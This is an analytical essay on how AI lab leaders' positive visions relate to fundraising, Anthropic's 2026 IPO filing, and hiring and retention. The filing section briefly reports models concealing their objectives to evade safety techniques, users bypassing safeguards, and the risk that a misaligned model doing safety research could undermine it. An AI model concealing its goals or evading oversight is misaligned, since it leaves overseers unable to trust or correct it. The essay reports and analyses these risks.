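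Such a picture can also hide the alternatives. Barkett argues that people who have accepted one never consider slower development or development by someone else. Joly and Le Renard (2021) likewise write in *The past futures of techno-scientific promises* that promises make a new technology appear necessary. Oldenburg and Papyshev describe a study of AI policy in China, the United States, France and Germany that found a "lock-in" effect, in which governments need returns on what they have invested and have to deliver what they have promised.

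But an imaginary has to be collectively held, so an essay by one executive can't be one on its own. This is why Barkett calls the essays only attempts at an imaginary. Oldenburg and Papyshev also cite an analysis of 302 responses to the draft of the European Union's AI Act that found several competing imaginaries, which suggests that no single picture of AI has become dominant.

The sociologist Stephen Hilgartner's term "vanguard vision" describes the essays better than "imaginary" does. A vanguard is a small group, close to a new technology, that claims the authority to say which futures are possible, which are desirable and which to avoid. Its vision becomes an imaginary only if much larger groups adopt it.

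Jens Beckert, an economic sociologist, explains why investors would listen to a vanguard. *Reflexive expectations in innovation financing* contrasts his "fictional expectations" with the rational expectations of mainstream economics. An insurer can calculate the chance of a house fire from past fires, but there are no past cases from which to calculate the chance that a lab will build superintelligence and profit from it. Investors still have to decide, so they rely on a story about how things might go. "Fictional" here means that investors act as if the story were true before anyone can know, not that the story is false.

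### Are the visions just signals?

A plainer economic account, which does not depend on these concepts, is that AI companies need enormous sums of money and the goodwill of governments, so their leaders tell investors that success is inevitable and tell regulators that it will help the sick and the poor. Barkett describes this account fairly and calls it "not wrong" but incomplete.

The account has a weakness that Barkett doesn't mention. In economics, a signal is informative when a strong company can send it more easily than a weak one, but any lab can publish an essay promising to cure cancer, and doing so costs almost nothing. Economists call this cheap talk, and it informs listeners only to the extent that they and the speaker want the same things. An author who names a date risks some reputation if it passes unmet, but Altman risks little because he is confident that "we'll get there"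 even if it takes longer.

Barkett objects that the economic account takes a company's interests as given. He thinks an executive who writes about the fate of civilisation is also helping to create a new role, the authorised steward of humanity's technological future. The essay then seems to express an authority that it helped to produce. Disclosure rules might be enough to deal with these visions if they are only marketing, but would leave most of the problem in place if the visions help decide who gets to speak for the future.

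The argument is clever, but one of Barkett's examples counts against it. He writes that the same claims from an anonymous blogger would carry no weight. That suggests much of the authority comes from running the company that makes ChatGPT or Claude, and that Altman and Amodei had it before they wrote their essays. Barkett could answer that the essays renew and extend this authority, which is plausible, but to show it he would need evidence that officials or journalists treated the two men differently afterwards.

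### "Deep hype"

Belsunces Gonçalves thinks the usual theories of hype don't fit artificial general intelligence (AGI). Ordinary hype is short-lived. People become convinced that an opportunity is about to disappear, rush in, and are then disappointed. "Deep hype" rests on a promise to transform civilisation at some undefined time. Almost nobody can check that promise now, so the excitement can last for years. Belsunces Gonçalves lists nine kinds of uncertainty that sustain deep hype. Four concern AGI itself: what the term means, what people would use it for, when it will arrive and how it will make money. The other five concern its effects on government, the economy, relations between countries, human survival and ethics. Fear sustains the hype as much as hope does, because a technology that might kill everyone also sounds too important to ignore.

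The paper's own examples don't show that the promised date keeps receding, which is part of its argument. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, gave even odds in 2011 that AGI would exist by 2028. In 2024 Amodei wrote that powerful AI could come as early as 2026, and in 2025 Hassabis spoke of 2030. These are different people making slightly different claims, but the dates hardly moved over 14 years.

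The argument also relies on a premise that is now out of date. Belsunces Gonçalves calls AGI a fiction "precisely because it is not technically feasible", while acknowledging elsewhere that experts disagreed about this. AI systems have since proved some of the most famous open conjectures in mathematics, and they often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. People can still argue about which system counts as AGI, but general AI is no longer purely imaginary. The account of how vague promises hold attention doesn't need the premise, because a vague promise can be profitable even if it is true.

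### What each account predicts

The accounts overlap, but they lead to different expectations about when visions should appear, who they are for and what happens when they fail.

| Account | Timing | Main audience | If the promise fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promise-requirement cycle | Early, then more specific each round | Funders, engineers and rivals | Funders leave, or someone rewrites the promise |
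| Sociotechnical imaginary | Repeated for decades | Governments and the public | One failure changes little |
| Vanguard vision | Before the public has settled what the technology means | Groups that might adopt the vision | The vanguard loses authority to rivals |
| Fictional expectations | When nobody can calculate the odds | Investors | Investors look for another story |
| Signalling | Just before a funding round, earnings call or vote | Investors and regulators | Readers discount the author's next promise |
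| Deep hype | At any time, with a distant or vague date | Investors, governments and the press | Few people notice, because the date was never firm |

Zuckerberg's 2025 letter, which came out hours before an earnings call, fits the signalling account best. The timing was probably deliberate, since Meta holds four such calls a year and a letter published on a random day would have about a 1% chance of landing on the same day as one.

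Failed promises would distinguish the accounts more clearly. If promises work only by signalling, an author who misses a dated promise should find it harder to persuade people next time. Past cases are mixed. Borup and Konrad found that expectations can collapse suddenly and then grow back, sometimes almost unchanged. People can also lower their promises on purpose. *Promises Past and Future*, a study of gene therapy, mentions research on clinics that adjusted expectations to enrol patients, so a modest promise can also help recruit people.

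### Why famous failures are a biased sample

Critics of AI visions often compare them with past promises that failed. The Expectations Network, a group of researchers founded in 2002, states in *About the network* that early hype is often "vastly disproportionate to eventual outcomes". It gives stem cells and nanotechnology as examples of fields that relied on visionary claims. But scholars of hype study technologies that people hyped, and the biggest disappointments make the best stories. MIT Technology Review looked back at one of its own issues from 1999 and concluded that innovators "stink at managing expectations", with Moore's law as the exception.

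Kept promises are easier to overlook, because once a technology works people stop thinking of it as a promise. A field that seems to have failed can also recover. A list of failures drawn up in 2003 would have included gene therapy and pig-to-human organ transplants. One of Brown and Michael's interviewees said that gene therapy had "died pretty much a death". Regulators have since approved several gene therapies, and surgeons have transplanted gene-edited pig kidneys into living patients.

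People also misremember the successes. Brown and Michael note that people tend to redefine their earlier expectations to match what happened. For example, MIT Technology Review wrote that circuits had doubled every 18 to 24 months "just as" Moore predicted, but he originally predicted a doubling every 12 months.

Even a complete list of kept and broken promises would not show whether promising helps. If 30 of 100 technologies promoted with grand visions succeeded, and 30 of 100 similar technologies developed quietly also succeeded, the visions would have made no difference to the success rate. But a historian who studied only the promoted technologies could still describe the 30 successes as self-fulfilling prophecies and the 70 failures as hype.

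It is also hard to tell how much Moore's law caused the progress it predicted. Moore extended an existing trend, and the industry's roadmaps came decades later, in the 1990s. Chipmakers also had good reasons to shrink their components without the prediction, because smaller ones were cheaper and faster. The shared schedule probably helped suppliers and manufacturers coordinate, but some of the progress would have happened anyway, and nobody can know how much. Similarly, if an AI lab cures a disease that its founder promised to cure, the promise may have brought in the money that paid for the work, or the founder may have guessed correctly where the research was going.

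## Do positive visions help labs raise money?

Labs have published several of their positive visions shortly before raising money, but they raise money so often that the timing is weak evidence. Anthropic's sale of shares to the public in November 2026 is a better case, because the company had to put its hopes, warnings and accounts in one legal document. Amodei told investors that AI would soon eliminate cancer, and they paid a record sum, but the company's growing revenue explains much of it.

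### Essays and funding rounds

Altman dated "The Intelligence Age" September 23, 2024. Nine days later, OpenAI announced that it had raised $6.6 billion at a valuation of $157 billion, including the new money. Amodei published "Machines of Loving Grace" on October 11, and six weeks later Amazon agreed to invest another $4 billion in Anthropic.

Altman's essay didn't start investors' interest in OpenAI, although these gaps are short enough to look like a campaign. Investors negotiate such large deals for weeks, and on September 11, twelve days before the essay, news reports described the terms as about $6.5 billion at a valuation of $150 billion before the new money. The final valuation on the same basis was $150.4 billion, so the essay can't have done much to raise the price. It may have reassured a few wavering investors, but the dates can't show that.

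Warnings also appear close to fundraising. Anthropic filed confidentially for a public listing after raising $65 billion at a valuation of $965 billion (Fiegerman, 2026, *Anthropic confidentially files for IPO after raising $65 billion*). Days after the filing, it published a blog post suggesting that the world might benefit from slower AI development, if Anthropic's global peers agreed and the agreement could be enforced. According to Bloomberg's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026), critics have long accused the company of "doom marketing", or advertising a product as so powerful that it is dangerous. If a hopeful essay near a funding round is evidence that hope attracts investors, this post is equally good evidence that fear does. Zuckerberg's July 2025 letter has the most suggestive timing, since it appeared hours before an earnings call, but Meta uses those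 calls to report to shareholders, not to sell new stock.

Documents written for investors are better evidence than dates. In a 2023 pitch deck obtained by the news site TechCrunch, Anthropic told investors that its models could begin to automate large parts of the economy, and that the companies with the best models in 2025 and 2026 might get too far ahead for anyone to catch up. This was a kind of vision, but it offered a lead over competitors, which is easier to profit from than a cure for Alzheimer's. OpenAI advised its early investors to think of their money "in the spirit of a donation" and said it was hard to know what role money would play after AGI. They invested anyway, though that doesn't show whether they believed what OpenAI told them.

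### A record share offering

A US company must file a Form S-1 with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the market regulator, before its initial public offering (IPO), when it first sells shares to the public. The form includes the prospectus, which describes the business and its risks to potential investors. Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on October 26.

Anthropic planned to charge $70 to $78 a share in its IPO and settled on $83, according to Inquisitr's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, above planned range* (2026). It offered 980 million shares at that price on November 18 (Anthropic, 2026). Existing shareholders selling their own stock received about $2 billion of the proceeds. The offering raised more than the $75 billion SpaceX raised in June, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026).

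Two days later Anthropic (2026) announced that the underwriters, the banks managing the sale, had used their option to buy another 147 million shares. NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026) put a separate private sale at $26 billion. The total in EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s IPO and Private Placement Generate $119.5 Billion* (2026) includes the initial offering, the extra shares and the private sale.

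| Part of the sale | Shares | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Original offering | 980 million | $81.3 billion |
| Underwriters' option | 147 million | $12.2 billion |
| Private placement | sold separately | about $26 billion |
| Total | | about $119.5 billion |

Anthropic's share price after the IPO is poor evidence about the effect of Amodei's vision. The shares closed at just over $97 on the first day of trading, even though US share indexes had hit seven-month lows (Stan, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*, 2026). Within eleven days, they fell 24% to $73.85 and then rose 44% to close at $106.45 on November 30 (AiSeek, *Anthropic closes at $106.45, its highest price since its Nasdaq listing*, 2026). A German market report has them at a record high around December 3 (*IPO-Absturz vergessen*, 2026). Amodei hadn't withdrawn or renewed any promise about medicine during those eleven days,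 and technology shares in general had been falling.

### Cures and catastrophes in one filing

Anthropic introduces itself in its SEC filing with a short positive vision. The company writes that AI, "if managed well", could speed up science, increase economic growth and "bring cures for major diseases within reach", according to ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026). The company also expects AI to change every part of the world economy more than industrialisation, electricity or the internet did.

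The filing comes with a letter from the founders. In *Anthropic is not pitching Normal Technology*, Stephen Turner (2026), who blogs about biology, quotes from both without distinguishing them. In these passages, Anthropic says it expects AI to greatly speed up biology and medicine, "potentially curing" cancer, Alzheimer's, heart disease, rare genetic diseases and the major infectious diseases. It also reports that it has begun to make discoveries with Claude, including a molecular machine that might become a gene-editing tool. It concedes that encouraging AI's benefits to society and preventing its harms is "to some degree in tension" with the incentives of a for-profit company.

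Anthropic's filing then describes the risks. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, counted about 94 pages of them out of roughly 300. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, cites a count of 69,800 words out of 240,000, or 29%. Anthropic warns that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", particularly if people misuse it or let it act with a high degree of autonomy. It adds that misaligned systems could act harmfully on their own and at scale.

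Some of the warnings describe things that have already happened. Anthropic states that its most capable models have shown abilities that could help someone develop chemical or biological weapons, and that people have bypassed its safeguards. Its models have also become better at evading some safety techniques, for instance by concealing their objectives, so its ability to measure their alignment "may decline". Claude writes a growing share of the company's code and does part of its safety research, so a misaligned model could undermine the work meant to detect misalignment. Anthropic also doubts that the whole insurance industry could cover the worst accidents.

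This document is more balanced than any of the labs' essays. It presents benefits and dangers together, while Amodei's essays treated them separately. But buyers can't learn from either the vision or the warnings how likely each outcome is.

### Does the filing play down danger?

Zvi Mowshowitz thinks positive visions help labs raise money. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), his summary of the company's filing, he complains that Anthropic mentions existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, and treats most alignment problems as routine. He thinks the company wants credit for a grand mission while sounding as much as possible like a normal business, and that it understates how much it would give up for safety.

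The wording on extinction supports him. Anthropic writes that "concerns have been raised both within our organization" and by researchers, regulators and others. That is an odd way to describe the opinion of its own chief executive, who has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%, according to Nolan. A buyer could take "within our organization" to mean a few worried employees.

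But Mowshowitz goes too far when he extends the complaint to danger in general. The filing's passages on weapons, evasion and concealment are specific and concern Anthropic's own models. After his post appeared, the company added to them in an amended filing of November 2, saying that it "may imminently meet" one of the thresholds in its Responsible Scaling Policy, its plan for handling increasingly dangerous models (Rijo 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). The threshold is for AI that dramatically accelerates progress. Turner read the original filing and had the opposite impression from Mowshowitz, writing that it didn't look like the S-1 of a normal technology.

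Bhaskar Chakravorti, a dean at Tufts University, objects instead that the filing discusses lost jobs, rogue agents and concentrated power only as things that might cost Anthropic money. He compared the filing with a register of 103 AI risks that he had compiled with Oxfam. He found that Anthropic mentions overreliance on AI once and never mentions deskilling, the loss of ability that comes from letting a machine do the work. He accepts that a prospectus is for investors, so he wants the company to publish a second document about the harm its products could do to everyone else.

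The length of the risk section isn't good evidence of candour either. Lawyers put warnings in a prospectus to protect the company if the shares fall, and adding more takes little effort. Before the filing appeared, Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) parodied the task facing Anthropic's lawyers with its own risk factors, one of which offered no guarantee that the company's products wouldn't bring down civilisation. Admissions about present facts are more informative because they can harm the company. Customers and rivals read them, and Anthropic warns that opponents may use its public statements about AI risk against it in court.

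### Why a prospectus is a stricter test than an essay

Altman can't be sued for being too hopeful about the 2030s in "The Gentle Singularity", but claims in a prospectus carry legal liability. Under section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, buyers who lose money can sue if the registration document misstated an important fact or omitted one they needed to avoid being misled. They don't have to prove that the company meant to deceive them. Directors and underwriters are also liable unless they can show that they checked the contents with reasonable care, so many people besides the chief executive have a reason to remove claims they can't support.

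The rules are much less strict about hopes. US judges call vague optimism "puffery" and usually reject lawsuits over it because, in their view, no reasonable investor would rely on it. Opinions are only slightly riskier for the company. In *Omnicare*, a 2015 case, the Supreme Court held that a sincere opinion isn't a false statement of fact just because it turns out to be wrong. Investors can still sue if the speaker didn't believe the opinion or made it misleading by leaving out facts about its basis.

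Predictions usually get additional protection. In 1995 Congress created a safe harbour that shields companies from private lawsuits over many forward-looking statements if the statements come with meaningful warnings. It excluded initial public offerings, because a company new to the market has no public record against which investors can judge its forecasts. Anthropic therefore could not use the safe harbour for its offering. It still had another reason to print so many warnings, because it could use an older doctrine that judges developed, "bespeaks caution", under which specific warnings can keep a prediction from being misleading.

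Among the claims about medicine, these rules are strictest on the smallest, that Claude helped discover a molecular machine. If it had not, the claim would be false today, and buyers might have a case. But a statement that AI could cure cancer can hardly be false. The law therefore works much better against a company that invents a result than against one that exaggerates what the result will lead to.

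The law also restricts what a company may say outside the prospectus. When Anthropic announced its confidential filing in June, it gave no price or number of shares and said that the announcement was not an offer to sell. It could say more in its roadshow, the presentations a company gives investors shortly before the sale. In a roadshow video from about November 10, Amodei said that cancer, Alzheimer's, heart disease and mental illness would be "relics of the past", and that he thought this would take less than a decade. TechSpot's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei uses IPO pitch to promise AI will eliminate cancer* (2026) reported that medical experts rejected the timetable because clinical trials take too long.

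Buyers can also sue over false statements in a roadshow, but the company has a defence if it took reasonable care. Amodei's "I think" also marks the prediction as an opinion. The prediction is still bolder than both the filing, which describes the same cures only as potential, and his 2024 essay. The timetable is consistent with his earliest date for powerful AI, but the essay allowed for exceptions, such as rare cancers and existing damage from Alzheimer's. He dropped those exceptions when he was selling shares, which is the clearest sign in the case that a lab uses its vision to raise money.

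### Did investors buy the vision or the revenue?

A lab can use a vision to raise money even if the vision doesn't affect investors' decisions. The simplest alternative explanation is that investors saw a company growing very fast. Rijo reported that Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.96 billion, more than 12 times the $1.38 billion of a year earlier. More than 11,900 customers had each brought in at least $100,000 over the previous year, and about 250 had each brought in over $10 million. Established customers had increased their spending about ninefold.

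A rough calculation supports this explanation. The offering valued Anthropic at about $1.5 trillion, or about 22 times its annualized third-quarter revenue of $67.8 billion. In May, investors had valued it at $965 billion. Its second-quarter revenue was $11.56 billion, or about $46.2 billion annualized, so that valuation was about 21 times annual sales.

| | May 2026 | November 2026 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
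| Valuation | $965 billion | about $1.5 trillion | about 55% |
| Latest or current quarter's revenue | $11.56 billion | $16.96 billion | 47% |
| Valuation ÷ annualised revenue | about 21 | about 22 | |

Sales grew almost as fast as the valuation, although the comparison isn't exact because the quarter hadn't ended when investors set the price in May. The roadshow video could therefore explain at most a small part of the rise in valuation, and investors also had other news to consider.

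There is also some direct evidence that people who bet on Anthropic's value in prediction markets cared about its sales. Mowshowitz notes that the company's value in these markets fell by about 4% when the third-quarter figure came out. Growth had slowed from 144% in the second quarter to 47% in the third. Comparing the market value just before and after the roadshow video would be a fair test of whether the vision affected it, provided no other important news came out at the same time.

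Revenue is a weaker explanation of why investors would pay 22 times sales. Anthropic made an operating loss of $567 million in the quarter, after a profit of $974 million the quarter before. It attributed the loss mainly to expensive computing power rented at short notice and to a programme that matches donations. It had also committed to spending about $895 billion, nearly all of it on computing and infrastructure. That is about 13 years of revenue at the third-quarter rate, and more than seven times what it had just raised. Investors who thought AI would remain no more than a useful office tool had little reason to pay so much.

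Investors must have believed in some larger future, but not necessarily one in which AI cures diseases. Anthropic would earn money if AI took over a large share of office work, even if cancer remained as common as before. The filing's claim about transforming every part of the economy is closer to what a shareholder needs to believe, and fast-growing sales make that claim more credible. Promises about disease may still help, for instance by making the investment feel worthy or by persuading investors that governments will leave the company alone. Amodei made a version of the second argument in the roadshow video, saying that the company that "gets the risks right" would have society's permission to build the benefits. This may be true, but the published evidence doesn't show that it changed what anyone paid.

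The final price was also lower than the $2 trillion valuation some had expected before the sale, according to EconoTimes. Amodei's unusually bold promise about disease didn't close that gap, although it's impossible to know how wide it would have been without the promise.

### OpenAI's delayed listing

OpenAI would be a useful comparison, since Altman has written more positive visions than Amodei and discusses risk more briefly in them. It filed preliminary paperwork with the SEC in June 2026, shortly after Anthropic, but in September Altman said the company had delayed its listing, according to NPR. EconoTimes reported that OpenAI had meanwhile lowered the valuation it was seeking from private investors to $1.25 trillion. Altman's essays evidently weren't enough to sustain the earlier target. If OpenAI does go public, its lawyers will have to decide how much of his optimism can go into the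 prospectus and which warnings must accompany it.

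## Do positive visions help labs hire and keep staff?

OpenAI's founders wrote their first public announcement mainly to attract researchers who could earn more elsewhere. It is harder to tell whether researchers still choose a lab for its mission, because the labs with the best-known missions also give employees shares that have risen enormously in value. Some employees have tried to hold their employers to the vision they joined to pursue, with limited success.

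### OpenAI's founding emails

Elon Musk helped found OpenAI in 2015 and later sued it, arguing that it had abandoned its charitable mission. The dispute made many of the founders' emails public. In one from May 2015, Sam Altman suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI". He proposed that the technology belong to the world through a nonprofit and that the people working on it get "startup-like compensation if it works".

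OpenAI's founders wrote its launch announcement with recruits in mind. Greg Brockman, now the company's president, wanted the announcement to appeal to researchers, "or at least the subset we want to hire". Musk first suggested one version for the general public and a longer one for recruiting, but about two weeks later he wrote that "the whole point of this release is to attract top talent". In his draft, he admitted that the pay was low and hoped the goal would matter more to the best people in the field. The announcement was closer to a mission statement than a positive vision, but the founders' emails are rare direct evidence of why a lab's leaders talk about benefiting humanity.

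OpenAI soon raised the pay anyway. On the day it launched, Altman told Musk that DeepMind was about to make everyone "massive counteroffers". He thought the recruits were "all motivated by the mission" but proposed paying each of them another $100,000 to $200,000 a year. Brockman later reported that the founding team's salaries rose from $175,000 to $275,000 the day after the launch, and that the founders had asked for a personal promise to ignore other offers.

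One negotiation gives a rough idea of how much pay OpenAI hoped recruits would give up for its mission. In February 2016 Andrew Tulloch was earning $800,000 a year at Facebook, while OpenAI's standard offer was a salary and bonus of $300,000. Brockman thought Tulloch, though worried about the pay cut, was very close to accepting. Musk told Brockman to offer more, but Tulloch stayed at Facebook.

Openness was also part of the attraction. In January 2016 someone signing as "Demis", presumably Hassabis, warned Musk that giving AI away might be dangerous, according to a thread published by Internal Tech Emails. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's leading scientist, replied to his co-founders that as they got closer to building AI it would be "totally OK to not share the science", but that sharing everything was still the right strategy for the time being "for recruitment purposes". Musk answered "Yup".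 Fortune (2024) reported that OpenAI itself published Sutskever's email in March 2024 to show that Musk had accepted a less open company.

In the same email, Sutskever wrote that the "Open" in OpenAI meant that everyone should benefit from AI once it existed, so he wasn't admitting that the whole mission was a recruiting device. But he expected the company to drop a policy that was attracting staff, and most recruits had no way of knowing he had said so. Two months later, Brockman drafted an answer for *Wired* saying that giving research away might not be the best approach in the long term. He gave safety as the reason and didn't mention recruitment.

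At the trial in the spring of 2026, Brockman agreed that he held a stake worth close to $30 billion and had paid nothing for it, Local News Matters reported. Musk's lawyer showed the jury a 2017 journal entry in which Brockman asked himself, "Financially, what will take me to 1B?" Brockman replied that the nonprofit now owned a stake worth as much as $200 billion, which he considered an extraordinary success for the mission. He also described recruiting Sutskever, who repeatedly agreed to leave Google and then wavered, until he said yes by text message just before the launch.

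One question at the trial was whether the founders' messages to Musk had created a charitable trust, a legal duty to use the company for its stated purpose (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI's lawyer told the jury that nobody had committed to keeping the business a nonprofit (Bloomberg Government, *Musk, Altman Make Final Pitches to Jury in Battle Over OpenAI*). The jury found that Musk had sued too late, and the judge accepted this advisory finding and dismissed his claims (OPB, *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk*, 2026), which left open whether the early promises were binding.

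### Meta's hiring drive

Zuckerberg first used money to recruit researchers. In late June 2025 Meta hired four from OpenAI, Jiahui Yu, Shuchao Bi, Shengjia Zhao and Hongyu Ren (Gurman and Wagner, 2025, *Meta taps four OpenAI researchers for Superintelligence team*). Altman said Meta had offered signing bonuses of $100 million. Meta replied that only a few leadership jobs came with total pay on that scale. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, later said that Meta had pursued half the people who reported to him and had $10 billion to spend on talent. He also said that Zuckerberg had delivered home-made soup to some of them (Fortune, 2025).

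Zuckerberg published "Personal Superintelligence" on July 30, about a month after those four researchers had signed, so it can't have helped recruit them, though he may have made the same case in private. The letter doesn't mention jobs, but parts of it could serve as a recruiting pitch. Zuckerberg contrasted Meta with unnamed rivals who, he said, want to automate all valuable work and leave humanity living "on a dole of its output". He also wrote that Meta had the resources to build "massive infrastructure", which matters to researchers who need computing power for their experiments.

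When Meta offered jobs to OpenAI's researchers, Sam Altman told them in an internal message that "missionaries will beat mercenaries", according to a *Wired* report quoted in Gizmodo's *OpenAI Hits the Panic Button*. He wrote that OpenAI cared about building AGI "in a good way", while other companies treated it as a means to some other goal. He predicted that Meta's methods would "lead to very deep cultural problems", according to TechRepublic's *Sam Altman Slams Meta's Hiring Tactics as 'Distasteful'*. But he apparently didn't expect the mission alone to keep staff. In the same message, he said OpenAI was reviewing pay for the whole research organisation. He also saw "much, much more upside" in OpenAI's stock than in Meta's, according to TipRanks.

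It wasn't enough to keep Daniel Gross, chief executive of Safe Superintelligence, the company Sutskever founded after leaving OpenAI. Gross left for Meta that same week.

Money didn't keep everyone either. Avi Verma and Ethan Knight each spent less than a month at Meta before going back to OpenAI (The Decoder's *Meta's superintelligence hires left for OpenAI after only a few weeks*, 2025). Yu left in August 2026 to start a company. He said he had realised that something crucial to humanity's future was getting too little attention, but he didn't say what it was (凤凰网's *小扎7亿重金挖来，华人AI大牛要离职创业，探索对人类未来至关重要的事*, 2026). Tulloch, whom OpenAI had failed to hire in 2016, had returned to Meta from the start-up Thinking Machines Lab and become one of the best-paid employees in the industry. In September, Albergotti's *AI researcher Andrew Tulloch is leaving Meta* (2026) reported that he was leaving too,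 for reasons that weren't clear.

Other people were still joining Meta. *Meta hires OpenAI veteran Luke Metz* (Fried, 2026) reports that Metz left OpenAI for Thinking Machines, then returned to OpenAI before joining Meta in August 2026. These moves make it hard to call him either a missionary or a mercenary.

### Which labs keep their staff?

The two main sources of figures are SignalFire, a venture capital firm whose software tracks more than 650 million professionals, and Zeki Data, a British company. SignalFire (2025) reported the share of employees who stayed for two years. According to TechRepublic's *Highest Staff Retention Rate of AI Giants is This Startup*, these employees were hired between 2021 and early 2023. OODA Loop published later SignalFire figures on how many engineers each company hired for every one it lost.

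Zeki used public information on 20,900 people in research and advanced engineering at ten companies. Nolan (2026) published Zeki's results in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*.

| Measure | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Still there after two years (SignalFire) | 80% | 67% | 78% | 64% |
| Engineers hired per engineer lost, 2025 (SignalFire) | 2.68 | 2.18 | 1.17 (all of Google) | 2.07 |
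| Researchers and engineers hired per leaver, 2025 (Zeki) | 22 | 5.7 | about 2 (third quarter of 2026) | 3 |

The companies rank in the same order in the last two rows, but Zeki's figure for Anthropic is eight times SignalFire's. The two firms counted different groups of employees, which may explain some of the difference. Even so, the gap is too large for the exact numbers to be reliable.

Hires per leaver also depend heavily on growth, because a company that is expanding quickly hires many people however many it loses:

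hires per leaver = 1 + (annual growth ÷ share of staff leaving each year)

Zeki found that research and engineering staff had grown by about 152% a year at Anthropic, 97% at OpenAI and 27% at DeepMind. If each lab lost a fifth of its staff every year, those growth rates would produce about 8.6 hires per leaver at Anthropic, 5.9 at OpenAI and 2.4 at DeepMind. The actual ratios at OpenAI and DeepMind are close to these, so growth could explain most of the difference between those two labs. Anthropic's actual ratio of 22 is much higher than 8.6, which suggests that it loses a smaller share of its staff, unless it grew far faster than usual in 2025.

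Amodei's vision is unlikely to be the reason for the 80% in the first row. Most people in that group reached their two years before he published "Machines of Loving Grace", and the last did so in early 2025, only a few months after it came out. DeepMind did almost as well although Hassabis has published no comparable essay, and OpenAI did much worse although Altman has written several. Anthropic's reputation for safety is older than the essay and could have helped. But SignalFire pointed out that Anthropic was "the hot new startup", which would attract people whatever its mission.

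### Mission, money and colleagues

Amodei refused to match Meta's offers, saying that it would be unfair to equally talented employees who hadn't received one. Employees who stayed turned down more money, but they could have done so because they believed in the company's mission or because they expected their Anthropic shares to rise, so their choice doesn't show that the mission kept them. Anthropic was worth about $170 billion in mid-2025 and about $1.5 trillion, almost nine times as much, when it sold shares to the public in November 2026.

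A source told Axios that Amodei has expressed concern about people joining for the money instead of the mission (*AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem*, 2026). Researchers also told Axios that they wanted computing power, influence over what their lab builds and freedom to follow their own technical approach. When people left Thinking Machines for OpenAI in January 2026, a former OpenAI researcher said the departures "have more to do with money than otherwise" (Fortune, 2026).

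DeepMind's staff losses show that many of these motives can operate at once. Current and former staff told Nolan about cash offers from Meta and Microsoft, low morale, frustration at Google's position in the AI race, and the chance to own shares in OpenAI and Anthropic before they went public. DeepMind had also begun holding back some sensitive papers for six months. Zeki's researchers think this may have weakened its appeal to scientists, as Sutskever might have predicted in 2016. Of the people who left in the year to August 2026, 25% went to Anthropic and 21% to Meta, so if Anthropic's main attraction was its safety mission and Meta's was very large salaries, the two worked about equally well.

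Colleagues also influence where researchers choose to work. John Jumper, who shared the Nobel Prize with Hassabis for AlphaFold, moved to Anthropic in June 2026, and two other AlphaFold researchers soon followed him. None of the three is known to have given Amodei's promise to speed up medicine as a reason, though it might well appeal to a biologist.

### Can staff hold a lab to its vision?

Seven OpenAI employees who thought the company was failing at its mission left and founded Anthropic in 2021, mainly because they didn't trust OpenAI's leaders to take safety seriously, according to Nolan's *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (2026). Personal slights and power struggles also contributed, as The Decoder's *Anthropic reportedly views itself as the antidote to OpenAI's "tobacco industry" approach* recounts. Most of the early recruits came from the AI safety community, and many from effective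 altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good.

By November 2026 Anthropic had more than 5,000 employees, and some of its old allies had turned against it. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had resigned in September over safety, joined more than 100 protesters outside the company's San Francisco headquarters on the day its shares began trading. They wanted a ban on AI autonomously building more powerful AI. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Nolan that Anthropic was "absolutely not the voice of the AI safety community". The company replied that it remained true to its vision and wanted AI companies to compete on safety.

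Resigning brings publicity but removes someone who might have objected to the next decision. Jan Leike, who helped lead OpenAI's research on controlling superintelligence, resigned in May 2024 and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI then disbanded his team, and he joined Anthropic.

Employees have much more power when nearly all of them threaten to leave at once. In November 2023 OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissed Altman, and more than 700 of about 770 employees said they might leave for Microsoft unless he returned. He was back within days. But the employees had used their power against the board responsible for protecting OpenAI's mission. They may have believed that Altman served the mission better. His dismissal had also put at risk a planned sale of employees' shares that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion.

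The largest recent effort was "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter published on July 28, 2026, that asked the US government to help develop ways of slowing AI if that ever became necessary. On the first day it had 1,134 signatures, all from people at companies building the most advanced models (SiliconANGLE, *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development*, 2026). It had more than 1,200 the next day (Nolan, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026) and 1,324 by August 2 (Willison, 2026). Even if all the signers had worked at Anthropic, they would have been only about a quarter of its staff.

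The letter is poor evidence that employees can control their managers, because some of the managers signed it, including Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. OpenAI also agreed that the world might one day need to "pace the rate of AI advancement", in a statement reprinted in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. The signers made their request to the government and didn't ask their own employers to stop anything. A week before the letter, OpenAI had disclosed the break-in at Hugging Face. Altman said the break-in had made OpenAI pause its own training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). It may also have made both staff and managers more willing to support a slowdown.

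Another letter put staff more directly at odds with their employers. Nearly 1,000 people at Google and OpenAI urged their companies to resist pressure from the US military to loosen limits on its use of AI (TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*). Anthropic had refused to let the military use its technology for domestic mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and Google and OpenAI were reportedly negotiating to take its place.

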